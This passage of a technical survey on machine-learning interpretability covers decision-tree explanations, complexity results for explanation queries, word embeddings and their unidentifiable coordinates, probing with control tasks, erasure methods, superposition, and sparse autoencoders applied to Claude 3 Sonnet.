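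Only a narrow class of functions can have trees with no unnecessary tests. The tree for "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" has none, because adding or removing "not" always changes the answer, as does swapping "good" and "bad". Quinlan's tree for Saturday mornings, which tests the outlook first, also has none. When Izza and colleagues gave similar weather data to IAI, it produced a tree that tested humidity first. The path for an overcast, humid day then had two tests, although overcast weather alone guaranteed the answer.

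The path is still faithful, because the program did test a and b before it reached c and d. The reader goes wrong by treating every test on the path as a reason for the output. Izza and colleagues worry that irrelevant symptoms could distract a doctor from the important ones. Their remedy is to remove the unnecessary tests, which took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. The result is a separate explanation made after the fact, but Rudin's objection does not apply to it because the method proves that it is correct.

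### How hard it is to question a model

An auditor may want to know more than which path an input took. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed to compare models by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. They considered trees, single neural units and networks with hidden layers, all with yes-or-no features. (Their results for trees also cover diagrams in which branches rejoin, as long as no path tests a feature twice.)

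In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems. Computer scientists know of no fast method for the hardest problems in any of these classes, and widely believe that none exists.

| Question about an input | Trees | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
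| Does this set of features guarantee the answer? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find the smallest change to an input that would change a tree's answer, a program can work upwards from the leaves, visiting each test once. It marks a leaf 0 if its answer differs from the current one and infinity if it is the same. At each test, it takes the smaller of the number on the branch the input follows and one more than the number on the other branch. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1, the number at the top is 1, because removing c turns yes into no.

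Networks have no such shortcut in general, because they can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not", and the hidden units in the network for ten pairs of words already compute "and". Combining the two can produce any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". A fast method for answering these questions about every network would therefore also solve problems about logical formulas for which decades of work have produced no fast method.

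All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks with hidden layers. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for a tree, but it is harder still for a network, since Σ₂ᵖ is a class thought to lie beyond NP. This is consistent with the quick method of Izza and colleagues, which finds a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A smaller sufficient set may exist, and it need not appear on any path. Compared with single units, trees make counting easier but finding the smallest set harder.

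*Even-if Explanations* (2024) later added the question of how much of an input can change while the answer stays the same, as in "the bank would have refused the loan even if the applicant had earned more". Answering it is again fast for trees and single units and NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. In the example with a, b, c and d, three of the four values can change together and the answer is still yes, because adding b while removing c and d leaves a complete pair.

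Barceló and colleagues' measure of interpretability concerns the worst case, and questions about particular networks may be much easier to answer than the table suggests. It also describes what a computer can calculate about a model, which may be very different from what a person can understand. Barceló and colleagues do not present it as the right definition of interpretability.

The results are also limited as a guide to choosing between a tree and a network for the same job, because "fast" is relative to the size of the model and the tree may be far larger. For the rule with k pairs of words, even a method that visits each of the tree's tests only once needs time that grows exponentially with k.

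### Equal size and equal accuracy

Compared with a network of the same size, a decision tree largely deserves its reputation for transparency. A balanced tree with 1,023 tests uses only ten of them to reach any one answer, while in a standard network with 1,023 weights, nearly all the weights can affect every answer. A reader can check each of the ten tests against the input, and a computer can quickly remove the ones that do not matter and find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. But understanding the whole tree would mean taking in 1,024 separate regions, and here the tree has no clear advantage over the network.

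The case for a simple model depends on whether it can match the accuracy of a less readable one, which varies by task. Rudin's three rules predict arrests as well as COMPAS and are far easier to read, so the case for a simple model is very strong there. The same may be true of some text tasks. In the tests by Grari and colleagues, the word tree identified spam more accurately than language models that were asked directly. But it misclassified about a third of the film reviews, which makes it too inaccurate to replace a language model for that task.

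The usual ways of closing such a gap make the tree harder to understand. A larger tree has more regions to understand. In the trees for printed letters, ten extra points of accuracy came with nearly 40 times as many paths. Combining the tree with others replaces its single path with a vote. Using more complex tests can keep the tree small, but the hardest part of the computation is then hidden inside those tests.

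## What word vectors and probes revealed, from 2003

Ordinary n-gram models treat each word as a separate symbol, so examples containing "cat" don't help them predict text containing "dog". In 2003 researchers showed that a neural network could learn a distributed representation of each word and predict text better than the best n-gram models. Each representation was a list of unlabeled numbers, and over the next two decades researchers tried several ways to find out what information the numbers contained and whether networks used it.

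### A list of numbers for every word

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave each word a vector, a list of up to 100 numbers. The network looks up the vectors of the last few words, joins them into one list and passes it through a hidden layer to produce a probability for every possible next word. The vectors start random, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence never occurs in the training text.

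After training on 800,000 words of varied English, the best network had a perplexity of 268 on new text, 14 per cent lower than the 312 of the best n-gram model. Averaging a network's probabilities with those of a trigram model lowered this to 252. The decision tree that Bahl and colleagues built in 1989 improved on a trigram model by only 4 per cent, although on different text. Bengio and colleagues left the interpretation of the vectors to future work and suggested starting with two numbers per word, which people could plot.

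*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) described a faster method with no hidden layer, part of a program called word2vec. Each word has a vector v, used when it is the current word, and a vector u, used when it is a neighbour. The score of a pair is u·v, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Training raises the scores of pairs of words that occur near each other and lowers the scores of randomly chosen pairs.

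Surprisingly, arithmetic on these vectors can solve many analogies. If one takes the vector for "Madrid", subtracts "Spain" and adds "France", the nearest word, excluding those three, is "Paris". With vectors of 300 numbers, this method solved about 61 per cent of such analogies. The relationship between a country and its capital is therefore roughly a direction in the space of vectors, though no single number in a vector has to represent it.

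### Why the numbers need not mean anything

The numbers in a vector are its coordinates, and word2vec's predictions don't determine them. Let M be any invertible matrix, which is a way of mixing coordinates that another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Replace every u by Mᵀu and every v by M⁻¹v. The score of each pair becomes

(Mᵀu)·(M⁻¹v) = uᵀMM⁻¹v = uᵀv = u·v

Every coordinate may have changed, but every score, and so every prediction, is the same as before.

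Suppose three words have two coordinates each, the first meaning "animal" and the second "large", and the neighbouring word "zoo" has the vector (2, 1). We can mix the coordinates by replacing each word's pair of numbers with their sum and difference. Changing the vector for "zoo" to (1.5, 0.5) then keeps its dot product with each word the same.

| Word | Original coordinates | Mixed coordinates | Score with "zoo" |
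|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| elephant | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 3 |
| house | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |

The scores are the same in both versions, but only the original coordinates have simple names. Nothing in the training objective favours them.

Even the similarity between two words can depend on this arbitrary choice. Researchers usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the original coordinates, "elephant" is equally similar to "mouse" and "house", with a cosine of 0.71 for both. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word by 10 and divide that of "zoo" by 10, the scores stay the same, but the cosine of "elephant" with "mouse" rises to 0.995 and with "house" falls to 0.10. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for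 word embeddings*, showed that word2vec and two other popular methods have this problem. Only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale leave all the cosines unchanged. They warned that one set of word vectors may seem better than another largely because of an arbitrary choice between equally good solutions.

Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) explain in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that this freedom amounts to K × K free choices for word2vec vectors with K coordinates, or 90,000 for 300 coordinates. Penalising squared length during training rules out most stretches but leaves every rotation, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove the remaining freedom by fixing the vectors of K neighbouring words in advance. This makes the coordinates unique, but it doesn't make them meaningful, because nearly any K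 vectors will do.

Retraining has a similar effect in practice. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) found that a retrained model generally differs from the original by something close to a rotation, so the words' coordinates change but their positions relative to one another stay roughly the same. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had seen much the same in NETtalk, which kept its groupings of sounds after retraining even though the roles of individual neurons changed.

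A hidden layer has much less of this freedom if it applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. In the network by Bengio and colleagues, the word vectors pass straight into a weighted sum, so the weights can undo any mixing of the coordinates. The hidden neurons then apply tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two neurons receive the sums z₁ and z₂, and someone wants to replace the first with a neuron that outputs tanh(z₁) + tanh(z₂). A neuron can compute tanh(z₁ + z₂), but not this total. If both sums are 1, the new neuron would have to output 1.52, which is outside the range of tanh.

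Apart from special cases, the only changes left are to reorder the neurons or to reverse the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. With neurons that compute max(0, z), one can instead multiply the incoming weights by a positive number and divide the outgoing weights by it. None of these changes mixes one neuron with another, so it makes more sense to ask what a single neuron responds to than what a single coordinate of a word vector means. Researchers have reported, for example, a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a review. But a neuron can also be hard to label, as the counting network showed.

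### Sparse vectors and the intruder test

Adding a penalty that depends on the coordinates can give them meaning. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but the absolute values of their coordinates add up to 1 and 1.41. Penalising this sum favours the first vector and, more generally, sparse vectors, in which most coordinates are zero. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues produced sparse word vectors that also had no negative values. Both restrictions match how people describe things, which is usually by a few features that are present. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but probably not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

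Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) showed in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* how to convert existing word vectors into sparse ones. Their program learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights become the word's new coordinates. The program keeps the rewritten vector close to the original while penalising the absolute values of the weights. This turned 300 coordinates into 3,000, of which about nine in ten were zero for a typical word.

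Faruqui and colleagues used a test called word intrusion to find out whether the new coordinates meant anything to people. They took the four words with the highest values on one coordinate, added an intruder from the bottom half of the list, and asked people to pick it out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Three judges averaged 57 per cent on the original vectors and 71 per cent on the sparse ones.

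*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) instead used a neural network to make sparse vectors. The network turns 300 coordinates into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, most of them close to zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from them. This is an early sparse autoencoder, a method that researchers later applied to the activations inside language models. The table shows the percentage of times people found the intruder for word2vec vectors and for GloVe vectors, which come from counts of words that occur together.

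| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

People did little better than chance on the original vectors. One of the GloVe coordinates with the largest values for "mathematics" has "robes", "tito", "aviation" and "backward" among its top words, while one of the largest in SPINE has "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum". SPINE also separated meanings of the same word. For example, "remote" has high values on one coordinate for villages and on another for buttons and keyboards.

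The earlier method did much worse here than in Faruqui and colleagues' own test, probably in part because they had tested only the coordinates that varied most between words, whereas Subramanian and colleagues chose coordinates at random. The comparison also somewhat favours SPINE, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings to maximise an automatic measure of how well the top words fit together, but ran the earlier method with its recommended settings.

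A good intrusion score shows that a coordinate's top words have something in common. It doesn't show what a middling value means, or whether a network that uses the vectors relies on that coordinate. The readable vectors were also sometimes less useful than the originals. Converting word2vec vectors with SPINE raised accuracy at sorting questions by type from 88.4 to 92.4 per cent, but lowered the correlation with people's ratings of word similarity from 68.4 to 62.8 per cent. With 2,000 or more coordinates, the top words fitted together even better, but performance fell severely. In the extreme case, every word would have its own coordinate, a local representation that contains no information about similarity.

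Progress on this test has since been slow. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the de facto standard, and found that SPINE did about as well as a newer method that uses 4,708 coordinates. Labels can help people use the coordinates, though. The coordinates in *Word Equations* (2020) are named after words, such as "ant", and people found the intruder significantly more often when they could see the name.

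### Reading a property with a probe

A vector can contain information even if no single coordinate has a clear meaning. To look for this information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. A linear probe gives each coordinate a weight, so if the coordinates have been mixed, different weights can undo the mixing.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads a sentence in both directions and gives the same word different vectors in different sentences. Their probe predicts a word's part of speech from its vector. For each of 45 parts of speech, it computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, then picks the part of speech with the largest sum. They trained the probe on about 40,000 labelled sentences while leaving ELMo unchanged. On new sentences,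 it was right 97.2 per cent of the time.

A probe that predicts parts of speech from ELMo's vectors may have learned much of the task from its own labelled examples, so its success does not by itself show that ELMo represents parts of speech. If the vector merely identifies the word, for instance, the probe can memorise that "the" is a determiner. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about its input.

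To address this, they designed a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech and kept it in every occurrence, whatever its role in the sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

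| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 20 on the meaningless one, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high score. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0) than on real ones (92.3). Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help.

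Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may therefore arise because its vectors make individual words easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

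Other researchers questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives "love" the same label every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb. This makes pure memorisation the best strategy, so the control is a poor imitation of a language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A property that is hard for a probe to learn then counts as harder to read, even if the probe eventually becomes accurate.

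*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that two ways of judging a probe conflicted. Its method, which prompts a language model for the label, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels, since the probe must still recognise the word and a good representation makes that easier.

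Despite these objections, control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for parts of speech to separate what the language model encodes from what a probe could memorise about each word. If a probe scores well on a property and poorly on the control, that is reasonable evidence that the property is easy to read from the activations. Later researchers have also compared probes with sparse autoencoders as ways to find a concept they already have in mind.

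### Information that a network does not use

A property can be easy to read from a network without affecting its answers. The counting network's hidden neurons don't distinguish "good" from "not bad", so no probe can use them to tell which of these reviews contains "not". We could add a third neuron that is 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and give its connection to the output a weight of zero. A probe could then detect "not" perfectly, but the network's answers would not change.

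In a real network, people usually can't see this from a single weight. *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) cites as a limitation of such analyses that their findings do not identify the cause of a prediction. To look for the cause, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. One method of concept erasure, for example, trains a linear probe for a concept, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe can detect the concept. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an erasure as successful if it damages the behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Erasing "dog" should make a model worse at describing pictures of dogs but not pictures of cars.

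A failed probe also doesn't prove that a property has no effect. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, warns that a linear probe may find almost no trace of a visual cue that still influences the decision. The cue's effect may be nonlinear, spread over other units, or already part of later steps in the computation. So recent work supports using probes to find what can be read from a model's activations, but not relying on them alone to explain an answer.

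### Erasing coordinates and words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, tested the importance of individual coordinates of word vectors. They set one coordinate to zero and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the right answer, averaged over many examples. With 50-coordinate GloVe vectors, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task, including tagging parts of speech and recognising names. Its size correlated with word frequency. So a coordinate can have a meaning in practice, even though the mathematics doesn't require one.

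When Li and colleagues removed coordinate 31 and retrained the classifier, coordinate 26, which also correlated with word frequency, became dominant. They removed both and retrained again, and performance did not drop. The original classifier had depended heavily on coordinate 31, but other coordinates held enough information to replace it. Importance scores of this kind describe how one trained classifier works, and another could perform the same task using different coordinates.

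The same method works for words, by erasing a whole word instead of a coordinate. In film reviews, the most accurate of three networks depended strongly on words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful". Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. Examples were "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These scores helped to explain the network's mistakes by showing where it had relied on a word's usual sentiment despite the context.

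Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how misleading word importance can be. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, as long as the network's answer stayed the same. The words left at the end should be the ones that matter. In one example, about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

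The network still had the whole passage, so it may have been picking out a likely answer without much help from the question. People were much worse at this, and their score on the reading task fell from 80.6 to 31.7 per cent when they saw the shortened questions. They preferred these questions to ones shortened at random only 53.7 per cent of the time.

Importance scores were also unstable. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. In these networks a word's effect depends on the other words, whereas a map of important words suggests that each word contributes a fixed amount, as in a linear model.

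The word "did" is also a much weaker explanation than the sets of features that Izza and colleagues extract from decision trees, which guarantee the tree's answer. Removing the other words of a question shows only that the model gives the same answer without them. The question "How much money did Astor invest?" also contains "did", but its correct answer is $100,000.

Decision trees can also fail this kind of test. If we delete the only word of the review "bad", the tree for the four short reviews still answers "unfavourable", because the empty text contains neither "good" nor "not". But a reader can predict this, because the path shows that the tree has no test for "bad". The network's behaviour surprised even people who had measured the importance of every word.

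Feng and colleagues attributed the problem more to the network's overconfidence on unusual inputs than to the method of measuring importance. Ordinary training does not teach a network to give low-confidence answers to nonsense, so they trained their networks further to do this on the shortened inputs. On the reading task, the average length of a fully shortened question rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0 per cent. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average length rose only from 1.5 words to 2.2.

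## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, from 2020

Probes test a network for properties chosen in advance, but they don't explain why single neurons are so hard to label. By 2020, researchers studying image classifiers had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is a proposed explanation for such neurons, and researchers use a method based on it, the sparse autoencoder, to find units inside a network that are easier to name.

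### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, as the word vectors for countries and their capitals had already suggested. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Most features then have no neuron of their own, and most neurons help represent several features.

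To see whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors on important features more heavily.

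For example, a network can represent five features, A to E, in two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only A is active, with a value of 1, the network recovers 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and zero for C and D, because negative results are set to zero. A negative bias can remove the false readings for B and E, and slightly longer directions then bring A back up to 1.

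The errors are larger when two features are active. If A and B are active, the network recovers 1.31 for each, which is too high but still picks out the right features. If A and C are active, their directions largely cancel, so the network recovers only 0.19 for each of them, and 0.62 for B, which is inactive.

A network could instead store only two of the five features, at right angles, or only four, as two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. The table gives the average squared error of each arrangement, summed over all five features, assuming that the features are equally important, that each is either 0 or 1, and that there is no bias.

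| Arrangement | One feature active | Two active | All five active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 0.19 | 0.94 | 5 |

The pentagon is best when features occur alone, and the pairs are best when two occur together. When all five are active, the directions in both arrangements cancel out, and storing only two features is better.

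Elhage and colleagues' trained networks changed in the same order. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was active in a fifth of inputs, it stored four as opposite pairs, and when each was active in a tenth, it stored all five as a pentagon. If the features are independent, 39 per cent of inputs with any active feature have at least two when each is active a fifth of the time, but only 20 per cent when each is active a tenth of the time. Storing more features than the network has dimensions can help only if the network replaces negative results with zero, because otherwise negative overlaps also cause errors.

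The pentagon also shows why one neuron can respond to several features. Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons, and A's direction matches the first. The second neuron then has an activation of 0.95 for B and 0.59 for C, so it looks mixed even if B and C each have a clear meaning. However the pentagon is rotated, at most one neuron can match a feature, because no two of the pentagon's directions are at right angles. If real networks work like this, critics are right that a typical neuron has no single meaning, but some other direction in the same layer may have one.

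*Distributed Representations: Composition and Superposition*, a note on the AI company Anthropic's research site Transformer Circuits Thread, argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two different ideas. In composition, a network represents a red circle by combining independent features such as "red" and "circle". A person can understand these features one at a time, however many combinations there are. Superposition saves more neurons by letting features overlap, but it is in tension with composition. Hinton and colleagues' example of chimpanzees and gorillas relied on shared properties, which is closer to composition. Much of what makes distributed representations useful may therefore be compatible with having parts that people can name.

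Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far results from such small networks would apply to real ones. They also had no firm definition of a feature. They provisionally defined it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron detects only one context, the network must split its prediction evenly among three words in the other contexts, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects either of two contexts, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore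 favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Critics have since argued that researchers misdiagnosed superposition in some real neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions that a network has packed together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggests this might be possible because superposition is only useful if few features are active at a time, so each set of activations should be a sum of a few directions from a long list. Faruqui and colleagues had rewritten word vectors as sums of this kind in 2015, and SPINE had used an early sparse autoencoder for the same purpose.

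Let x now stand for the activations of one layer of a language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the following version, for a dictionary of F features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The top line is the encoder, which calculates how active each dictionary feature is. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its feature's activity, and a constant c. The loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt activations to a penalty on the features' total activity. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making every f smaller and every d longer, without changing x̂.

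In the pentagon, the activations that B produces equal B's direction, but they also equal 1.62 times A's direction plus 1.62 times C's. Both descriptions have zero error. The penalty is λ for B alone and 3.24λ for A and C together, so training favours the description with one feature.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length 1 is present with strength a, and the autoencoder gives it strength f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that addresses problems caused by the penalty and achieves a better balance between accuracy and sparsity.

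Older forms of dictionary learning search for the best combination of directions separately for each set of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this is too slow for modern language models. Bricken and colleagues also avoided it because a powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an encoder works much like one of the network's own layers.

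### From one layer to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a very small version of the transformer, the kind of network that large language models use. It had a single layer with 512 neurons. They learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from 8 billion sets of activations, and they mainly studied one with 4,096 features.

One member of the team scored 162 neurons and dictionary features for how clear and consistent their meanings were, without knowing which were which. The rater saw text from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a reader sees only the text that activates them most. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median dictionary feature scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

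They examined a few features much more closely. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script's share is 98 per cent when the feature is strongly active and 25 per cent when it is barely active. No neuron corresponds to the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

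Bricken and colleagues tested whether the model uses such features by ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. With the Arabic feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they instead fixed a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched the feature's label. The autoencoder learned only from the layer's activations, so these effects on the model's output are independent evidence for the labels.

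Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. Of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. Another Claude model wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

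Some features were surprisingly abstract. One was active on many kinds of mistake in computer code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. The model reported an error in correct code when Templeton and colleagues set this feature to a high value, and ignored a real error when they set it to a strongly negative one. When they forced on a feature for addition, the model gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Setting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the bridge.

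Such extreme values show that a direction can change what the model writes, but not that the model normally uses it that way. Ablation, which removes a feature, is closer to normal operation. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a passage in which John wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". The model's preference for "sad" over "happy" fell most when they removed a feature for wanting to be alone or one for sadness. Other researchers later joined dictionary features into circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out one piece of a model's behaviour.

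### Comparing neurons and directions with human readers

The ratings of features in language models came mostly from one researcher and from other language models. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 481 people, but they studied image classifiers rather than text models and used a different kind of dictionary learning, non-negative matrix factorisation.

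For each of 80 neurons in a classifier, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They then compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, along with nine contrasting images, and had to pick which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

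| Classifier and contrasting images | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, least activating images | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, images of similar things | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, images of similar things | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Colin and colleagues added the images of similar things because participants could sometimes succeed without finding the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, participants could choose the new image without a monkey. Adding similar images only partly fixed this. The directions affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the extra readability did not come from choosing unimportant parts.

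The advantage of between 4 and 9 points is much smaller than the gap between 0 and 12 in Bricken and colleagues' ratings. One likely reason is that participants saw only strongly activating images, which can make a polysemantic neuron look clearer than it is. The image classifiers' neurons may also have been easier to read than those in large language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that clean neurons seem to be rare. The experiment supports the general claim that learned directions are easier to read than neurons, but it doesn't measure how much easier they are to read in text models.

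### What the dictionaries miss

A dictionary only approximates a layer's activations, whereas a path through a decision tree leaves nothing out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their layer's activations with the output of the 4,096-feature autoencoder, the model's loss rose by 21 per cent of the increase that switching off the layer would have caused. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

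A larger dictionary reduces the error. With 131,072 features, the loss rose by only 5.5 per cent of the amount it would have risen without the layer. But Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into such figures, because they expected a long tail of features that each explain very little. Missing a rare concept adds little to the average error, so a dictionary with a low error can still lack the concept behind a particular answer.

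Dictionary size also affects which features a researcher finds. The single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary splits into more specific features in their larger dictionaries.

| Dictionary features | Never active in 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Other concepts get their own features only when the dictionary is large enough. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. As a rule of thumb, a concept is more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency in the text reaches about one divided by the number of live features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live features.

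Templeton and colleagues argue that splitting is not arbitrary, because the new features point in similar directions to the old one and have related meanings. They add that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This answers the worry that the dictionary has lost the information, but the reader still has no name for the concept and has to work out the combination.

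Some features seem not to be artifacts of a single dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second small model from different starting weights and found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature. But a label such as "San Francisco" can cover one direction or eleven, depending on the dictionary size the researcher chose. A decision tree is also one of many possible trees, but once it is built, nobody has to choose how finely to divide its tests.

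### The comparison with simple probes

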